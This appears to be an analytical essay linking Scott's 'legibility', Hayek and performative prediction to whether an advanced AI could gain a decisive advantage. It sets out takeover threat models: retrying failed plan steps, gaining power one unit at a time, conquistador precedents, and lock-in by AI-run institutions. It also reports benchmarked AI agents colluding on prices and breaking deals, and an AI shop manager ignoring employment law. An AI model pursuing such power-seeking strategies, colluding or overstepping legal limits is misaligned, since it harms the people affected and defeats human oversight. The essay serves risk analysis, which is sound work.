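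The political scientist James C. Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, uses the word legibility for simplifying a society or landscape so that a central authority can measure and manage it. Premodern rulers knew very little about who their subjects were, where they lived or what they owned. To find out, officials gave people permanent surnames, replaced local weights and measures with standard ones, and drew up registers of land. A land register also changes what it describes, because the law treats the person named in it as the owner.

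Scott compares this to beekeeping. To get honey out of an old straw hive, a beekeeper usually had to drive off the bees and often destroyed the colony, because every hive had a different layout inside. A modern hive has removable frames and a barrier that keeps the queen from laying eggs among the honey. The beekeeper can take some honey without guessing where the bees have put it, and leave them enough for the winter.

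### A forest in straight rows

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony were running short of wood and wanted to know how much their forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then counted the nails left in the boxes to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained. With tables of these figures, a forester could estimate the yield of a forest from his office.

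Real forests didn't match the tables well, so foresters planted new ones that did. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of a single species and age, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. Fairly unskilled workers could look after such a forest by following a few rules. The first crop took about 80 years to mature and was so profitable that few foresters wanted to go back to mixed woodland. Forestry schools around the world taught the German method.

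The second crop grew much worse. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce forests lost 20 to 30% of their production over two or three generations. The first crop had apparently lived off rich soil that the old forest had built up. With the underbrush and dead wood gone, the soil grew thinner. Pests that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms flattened whole stands. Foresters put up nest boxes to replace the hollow trees where birds had lived, and brought in ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after. In their tables, foresters had treated everything except the timber as constant, which was close enough to true until the new forests changed those conditions.

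The foresters may not have made a mistake by their own standards. The loss of 20 to 30% is relative to earlier spruce crops, and the later crops may still have produced more saleable wood than the mixed forest had. At an interest rate of 3%, losing a quarter of a harvest in 80 years is equivalent to losing about 2% of a harvest today. The peasants clearly did lose, because they had relied on the old forest for grazing, food and medicines that the tables didn't include. An agent that needed only one good harvest, perhaps to win a struggle for power, might choose the spruce plantation even if it foresaw these losses.

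### When simplification becomes a disaster

Scott argues that the worst disasters of social planning need four conditions:

1. Officials simplify nature and society so that they can administer them.
2. The planners hold what he calls a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical faith that science lets them redesign society from scratch.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
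4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or economic collapse.

The first condition is harmless by itself, and Scott says modern governments need it to provide public health and relief for the poor.

Soviet collectivisation met all four. In the late 1920s, millions of peasant households farmed in ways that varied from village to village, and officials could only guess how much grain each had. The government forced the peasants onto large collective farms, where it was much easier to count the grain and take it away. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. Harvests fell, and millions died in the famine of 1932–33.

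Scott thinks such schemes fail because they exclude local knowledge, which he calls mētis, a Greek word for knowledge that comes only from practical experience. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers follow the official rules exactly, and production almost stops, evidently because the rules leave out much of what the workers normally do. Similarly, a farmer knows which corner of a field floods in spring but may never have had a reason to tell anyone.

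The economist Friedrich Hayek had already made a similar argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He thought a planner's main difficulty is getting the facts, because they are scattered among millions of people who each know something about a particular time and place. A shipping agent, for example, knows which ship is leaving half empty this week. National statistics have to leave out such details, and a report sent to the capital would arrive after the ship had left.

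Hayek concluded that people on the spot have to make many of the decisions. They don't know what is happening elsewhere, but he argued that they can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know about the closure.

(The economist Brad DeLong, reviewing Scott's book, finds it odd that Scott reached these conclusions without acknowledging the economists who got there first. Scott does say that he isn't making Hayek's case for free markets, because large companies also impose uniformity when it pays.)

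Collectivisation failed as a way to grow food, but it gave officials control of the grain, which they kept collecting during the famine. If an agent wants power and doesn't care what happens to people, the harm a scheme like this does to them is no reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

### Standards that worked

An obvious objection to Scott is that he chose his cases because they failed, as is clear from the book's subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. Failures alone can show how simplification goes wrong, but not how often. Scott admits that someone with a new way of looking at things is tempted to see everything through it.

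Many such efforts have succeeded. Standard weights and measures let strangers trade without arguing about the size of a bushel. Dockworkers used to load sacks and barrels by hand, but now a crane can move any shipping container between any ship, train and lorry built for it. Health workers eradicated smallpox, and the last natural case was in 1977.

Shipping containers and units of measurement standardise much less than a collective farm does. Every container has the same corners for a crane to grip, but the owner can put almost anything inside. Farmers who weigh their crops in kilograms can still choose what to grow. Both standards leave people free to use their local knowledge.

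The smallpox campaign was more intrusive, but it had a narrow target. The virus infected only humans, and its rash was easy to recognise. Health workers used local knowledge to find it, showing villagers pictures of the rash and asking where they had seen it, then vaccinated people around each case. If they missed somebody, new cases appeared within weeks, whereas German foresters had to wait most of a century to see their mistake. Once the virus was gone, the campaign could stop.

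These successes are only a limited guide to controlling a society. A port manager can predict how many containers will fit on a ship, but not what people will buy next year. An agent that wanted to predict an election would have to standardise much more than containers, which would bring it closer to the failures Scott describes.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem, in which people's responses to a forecast change what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it thinks the borrower is likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely.

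Their simplest mathematical example is a biased coin, but it works equally well for a bank. Suppose half the applicants have steady jobs and half don't. If forecasts had no effect, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would repay. The bank forecasts a repayment rate of ½ + θ for the first group and ½ − θ for the second, and sets interest rates accordingly. The real rates are then

½ + (0.1 + 0.3θ) and ½ − (0.1 + 0.3θ)

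The bank starts with θ = 0.1, finds that repayment rates have moved, and updates its forecast to match. After enough updates it reaches a stable point, where its forecast is the best possible one for the world that forecast produces. Here, θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, so θ = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143.

A forecast's score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where repayment is 1 and default is 0. This equals ¼ − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², which is smallest at θ = 0.25.

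| | Forecast for the two groups | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First forecast | 60% and 40% | 63% and 37% | 0.234 |
| After one update | 63% and 37% | 63.9% and 36.1% | 0.231 |
| Stable point | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Smallest error | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% | 0.225 |

The forecast with the smallest error is wrong about both groups by 7.5 percentage points. It scores best because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes the bank's customers more unequal. This pushes both groups further from 50%, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

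In this example, each update removes 70% of the remaining gap to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating reaches a stable point if people don't respond too strongly to changes in the forecast and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape. When any of their conditions fails, updating may never settle down. Suppose a road jams only when it is forecast to be clear, because drivers avoid it otherwise. A forecaster who predicts whatever happened last time will alternate between a jam and a clear road, and will be wrong every time. The forecast with the smallest error is a 50% chance of a jam, which is off by 50 percentage points whether or not the road jams.

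A forecaster can also settle on a bad forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which this stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best forecast. An agent that only learns from what people do would miss the better forecast, but one that understood its own influence could choose it.

### The power to steer

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) ask how much a company can gain in this way. A video site can make more money by learning what its viewers like. It can also steer viewers towards videos that are easier to predict and sell advertising on, or reward creators for being consistent.

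They define a company's performative power as the largest average change in behaviour that it could cause:

P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the company took action f, and dist measures how different the two are. The definition doesn't require anyone to know how the change comes about. They then prove that

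error from learning alone ≤ error from the best steering + 4LP

where L is how much the error can change when behaviour changes by one unit. If P is close to zero, steering gains almost nothing, and the company may as well just learn.

In their simple model of a monopoly, people change their behaviour to suit the company only up to the point where an alternative looks better. The company has more power if it can treat each person differently, and less if people have good alternatives. A single rival with an equally good service can reduce its power to zero, but companies that collude can regain it. This fits Scott's last two conditions, since a state that closes its borders and bans its rivals leaves people with no alternative.

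*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) later measured this power on real search engines. The study gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. The effect of ranking seemed even larger on Bing, though there was less data.

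The researchers could do this without forecasting what any particular person would search for. But choosing a different link takes almost no effort, and people's beliefs are much harder to change. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that platforms constantly run experiments on their users but rarely let outside researchers do so. The best-known exception is a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Changing people's feeds for about three months altered what they saw but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes.

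### What more intelligence would fix

A superintelligence could avoid some of the failures Scott describes. German foresters planted straight rows partly because assistants with boxes of nails couldn't keep track of anything more complicated. With enough sensors, a superintelligence could track every tree in a mixed forest, so it wouldn't need to simplify the forest to know what was there. It could also test different methods on small plots and notice the soil getting worse long before the second crop. But as Scott points out, officials also leave things out because they have no interest in them. A more intelligent forester who cared only about timber would still leave the peasants' grazing out of the tables.

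Unstated knowledge is a weaker obstacle than it used to be. A machine can learn from examples what nobody has put into words, as the weather networks did, so it might learn a farmer's skills by watching the farmer work. Hayek's argument is also mainly about a distant planner, whereas a superintelligence that could copy itself might put a copy on every farm and let it decide. The copies would still have to share what they found, but they might have less reason than people to lie about it.

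People who don't want to be controlled are a bigger problem. Scott remarks that taxpayers, unlike trees, are political actors. According to a historian he cites, no community in seventeenth-century France paid more than a third of what it owed in the main land tax. Later, French officials taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, which was much easier than measuring the houses. People responded by building houses with fewer windows, which made the count a worse guide to a house's size. *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, a summary of Scott's argument, reports that having fewer windows damaged health in the countryside for over a century.

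This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with loan applicants who changed details such as how many credit lines they had open, which made them look safer without making them more likely to repay. A more intelligent bank would find measures that are harder to fake. But a government that rewards citizens for seeming loyal will find it hard to tell who is loyal, however many of their conversations it records. Opponents who choose their moves at random would be even harder to predict.

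### Could AI make an institution permanent?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could overcome many of these problems. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They don't say how likely this is.

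Their argument starts with how an institution could store knowledge. Written laws can't cover every situation, but the institution could store whole artificial minds, or copies of human ones, and ask them to judge new cases. This would preserve much of what the founders knew but never wrote down. Digital copies can correct their own errors, and keeping them in many places would prevent a local accident from destroying them all.

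The institution would also need AI workers that faithfully pursued its goals. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to make them, but suspect that people could solve the problem with enough time and effort. Even then, the workers' goals might drift as they learned new things. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, or ask several copies and go with the majority. If each copy made a bad decision 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would go wrong about once in 3,400 decisions, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

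None of this requires a long forecast, because the institution would keep comparing its behaviour with a stored standard and correcting any deviation, like the pinball player with the magnet. But majority voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. KataGo kept misjudging rings of stones after its developers had trained it on the problem, and a thousand copies of it voting together would probably misjudge them too. An institution run by copies of one mind would be similarly vulnerable to any flaw they share.

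The institution would also have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. That would let it build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else and watch people closely enough to keep them from building powerful weapons. Goodhart's law would be less of a problem here, because the institution would only need to know whether people were building weapons, not what they really believed. But the argument is about an institution that already has power. A group still fighting for control would face rivals who could hide things from it and offer people an alternative.

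Even a dominant institution might meet situations that its original goals didn't clearly cover. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious one could prevent this by halting technological and social progress. This would be the most extreme way to simplify society, and they note that it could be fatal, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years and an institution that had stopped progress too early would have no way to leave.

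## Whether a decisive advantage requires long-range forecasting

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination, but his definition doesn't specify how an agent would gain that lead. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required depends on the agent's situation, because technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a dominant agent might have to withstand every later attack.

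An agent could pursue a decisive advantage through a single long plan in which each step depends on the one before. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might require setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building undetected laboratories. An agent could instead build up a lead gradually, by taking opportunities as they arise and correcting its mistakes.

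### Twenty links in a chain

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that they all work is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Suppose the agent can also notice when a step fails and retry it once, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens 1% of the time. The chance that the whole plan works rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

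| Steps in the plan | One try at each step | Two tries | Three tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | 90% |

The agent's forecasts are equally good in all three columns. It only has to notice that a step has failed, which is usually much easier than predicting the failure.

But some failures don't allow a second try. A failed step may warn opponents, who then prepare for the next one or switch the agent off. It may also use up something irreplaceable, or take so long that the opportunity passes. If half of all failures end the plan, the chance of completing 20 steps falls from 82% to 32%. Even when a second try is possible, an agent that failed because it misunderstood the situation may fail again for the same reason. If every failure allows a second try but only half of those tries work, the plan succeeds 36% of the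 time.

Barak and Edelman point out that a program learning chess can try a move, see what happens and go back to the same position, which nobody can do in the real world.

It is hard to imagine a takeover without at least one open move against people who would resist it. If the open move is the only one of the plan's 20 steps that doesn't allow a second try, the plan still works 74% of the time. A single step without a second try therefore protects people only if it is unlikely to work. If the open move had a 20% chance of working, the whole plan would have about a 17% chance, or 20% if every other step were certain to succeed.

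### Small stakes and large ones

An agent that builds up a lead gradually doesn't need any particular step to succeed. Suppose a small group has 5 units of power and the rest of the world has 95, and the two sides compete in a series of contests until one has everything. The table compares contests for one unit at a time with contests for everything the group has, or for only what it needs to reach 100 if that is less.

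| Group's chance of winning each contest | Chance of ending up with everything, one unit at a time | Chance of ending up with everything, large stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 1 in 300 million | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 63% | 8% |
| 60% | 87% | 12% |

With small stakes, a slight edge is enough for the group to win most of the time, and the size of the world hardly matters. If the rest of the world had 995 units instead of 95, a group that won 55% of the contests would still have a 63% chance of taking everything. The same edge helps very little when the stakes are large, because one early defeat ends the attempt.

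People at a slight disadvantage should therefore try to force a large contest early, while the group still has little, instead of losing one unit at a time. To do this, they would have to notice what was happening and agree to act. The model also assumes that the group keeps its advantage as it grows, but its opponents might learn from each defeat or unite against it.

### Three conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses evidence from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

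Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, knowing very little about the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage. Then he learned that the Spanish governor had sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, because his expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated this force in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 a revolt drove him out of the capital with heavy losses, but the city of Tlaxcala took him in. Ten months later he began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and won.

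Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. By Kokotajlo's account, he had carried out the plan by 1513.

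Kokotajlo credits the conquerors with ambitious long-term plans. They did have long-term goals, but Cortés can hardly have foreseen that his own government would attack him or that Tlaxcala would help him. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a mostly diplomatic process that can start small. The process is much like winning one unit at a time, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and some rivals join without a fight.

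Not every step was small, however. If Pizarro's ambush had failed, his 168 men would probably have died. Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards in Mexico were also nearly wiped out several times.

Several readers thought he had given the conquerors too much credit and smallpox too little. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says that the disease contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance. In the Inca empire, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. (EBSCO's account suggests that earlier Spanish expeditions probably brought it.)

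Kokotajlo also argues that the numbers were too lopsided for disease to explain the result. Tenochtitlán had about a thousand times as many troops as Cortés landed with. Even if disease had destroyed nine tenths of the city's strength, its advantage would still have been about a hundred to one. Kokotajlo's critics answer that an epidemic on that scale also kills commanders and ruins harvests, so an empire may lose a far larger share of its strength than of its population.

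Nobody planned the epidemics or the civil war, but the Spaniards gained from them because they were in a position to act. Unpredictable events can protect defenders, but they can also help an opportunistic attacker.

Who conquered whom is also debatable. The historian Matthew Restall emphasises in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, only about one in 80 to one in 200 attackers was Spanish. An AI might similarly rely on people who had their own reasons to help it. According to Kokotajlo, the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

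That control was far from complete domination. The Spaniards took 40 years to secure the Inca empire. One reader of the talk points out that in Mexico they worked through local rulers and existing taxes for a long time, and that the last native rebellion ended only in 1933.

The choice of cases is another problem, because someone who searches for successful conquerors will find them however many others failed. Kokotajlo predicted that he would find a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro, and he found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. When an audience member asked about failures, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly died too. Most of the failed parties never met an empire, so their deaths are weak evidence of how well empires could defend themselves,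 but they do suggest that the famous conquerors were lucky to get as far as they did.

Spain could keep sending expeditions after many had failed, but a conquistador who died could not try again. If a dozen expeditions each have a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. A world with many AI systems might face a similar series of attempts, though people could learn from each failure. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* applies the comparison to rival AIs and acknowledges that it rests on assumptions that may not hold, including that some AIs would foresee their rivals overtaking them. Such an AI would have a reason to act early, but it would also have less time to try again if it failed.

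The three conquests make it plausible that a small group with modest advantages can sometimes take control of a much larger society without forecasting far ahead. They can't show how often such attempts succeed.

### Long tasks and long plans

In 2022, Barak and Edelman predicted that AI would gain least from its intelligence over long horizons. AI systems can now work on their own for much longer than they could then, which might seem to refute the prediction.

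The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and the later Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

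These figures measure the length of a task, not how far ahead a model can forecast. A programmer may spend two days on a program, but the same code does the same thing every time it runs, the programmer can test every change, and nobody is trying to make the program fail. An agent could get much better at long tasks in a stable setting like this without being able to carry out a ten-year business strategy.

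Running a shop is a closer test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, and Epoch AI says even the best models earn only a small fraction of that.

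In a competitive version, models run rival machines on the same street and can email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, an average of $11,182. This figure can't be compared directly with the $63,000, because competition lowers everyone's profits. The competitive version is the better test of dealing with unpredictable rivals, but it only measures how the models do against one another and doesn't show how close any of them comes to the best possible result.

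Real customers are harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office, run by a version of its model Claude. The shop lost money at first, but newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second phase. One of the most effective changes was making Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer, which improved its feedback without helping it forecast further ahead.

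Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive. It cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Employees kept fooling them both. One got them to agree to an onion contract of a type that US law has banned since 1958. Another persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had won an election to be chief executive.

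In April 2026 Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna, also based on Claude, in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000, two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months just over $60,000 was left and the shop had taken in about $20,000. It was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten a policy it had written itself.

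Luna's results are weak evidence for Barak and Edelman's argument, though they look bad for AI chief executives. The argument is about limits that would remain even for a very intelligent system, and Luna's known mistakes had little to do with those limits. A better memory or a quick look at the usual price of the book would have prevented some of them. There is also no identical shop with a human manager for comparison, and five months' rent alone would come to $37,500. A fairer test would compare two similar companies over several years, one run by an AI and the other by a person with AI advisers.

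Open forecasting tournaments, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for the same future events, test prediction more directly. But near the limit of what anyone can know, even a perfect forecaster scores only slightly better than a less accurate one. Suppose every question is about an event with a 70% chance, and nobody can find out anything more. A forecaster who always says 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for one who always says 60%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 340 independent questions.

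That small difference could still be valuable to someone who acts on many forecasts. Suppose a contract pays £1 if the event happens and costs 65p. The better forecaster buys it from the other and gains 5p on average. AI and human forecasters could therefore score nearly the same in a tournament even if one side's advantage was large enough to make it rich. The tournament also wouldn't test whether a forecaster could change the events, as an agent seeking power would want to.

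### When both sides face the same uncertainty

The limits on forecasting apply to people too, so an agent competing with them only has to do better than they do.

Suppose two armies have the same weather forecast, which is useful for ten days. One can move in three days, so it can wait until the forecast shows clear skies and attack before the weather changes. The other takes four weeks to move, so it has to set out without knowing what the weather will be when it arrives. The faster army has an advantage even though it knows no more than the other. A superintelligence that thought and acted much faster than human institutions could have the same kind of advantage over them.

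Resources can matter as much as speed. An agent with enough money can survive bad luck that would ruin a rival, and one with many copies can lose some and carry on. Early in a struggle these advantages would mostly belong to people, who have nearly all the money, factories and soldiers. Hedging against bad luck would use up much of a small agent's resources but little of a government's. Opponents can also choose their moves at random, which stops the agent from gaining by predicting them, but randomness doesn't make up for a large difference in strength.

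Defenders may have the same tools. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI assistance could make far more use of provably secure software, which would close off many ways of breaking in. They add that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, so a less capable system might be able to check the work of a more capable one. Kokotajlo, however, thinks that in a world full of AI systems under human control, one that was somewhat better than the others might still take over.

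It probably matters a great deal whether the defenders know what they are facing. The Inca emperor let Pizarro approach because he didn't expect an ambush. When an American fleet came to force open Japan's ports in 1853, the Dutch had already warned the Japanese government, which had followed events abroad for years through its small foreign trade. Japan had to accept trade treaties on bad terms, but no foreign power conquered it. (The Americans may also have wanted less than the conquistadors did.)

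Even if unpredictability makes each increase in intelligence less useful, as AI Impacts argues, the agent could still win if it kept a small advantage over many contests and could recover from losing any one of them. The defenders' best chance would therefore be to catch it early and prevent it from trying again.
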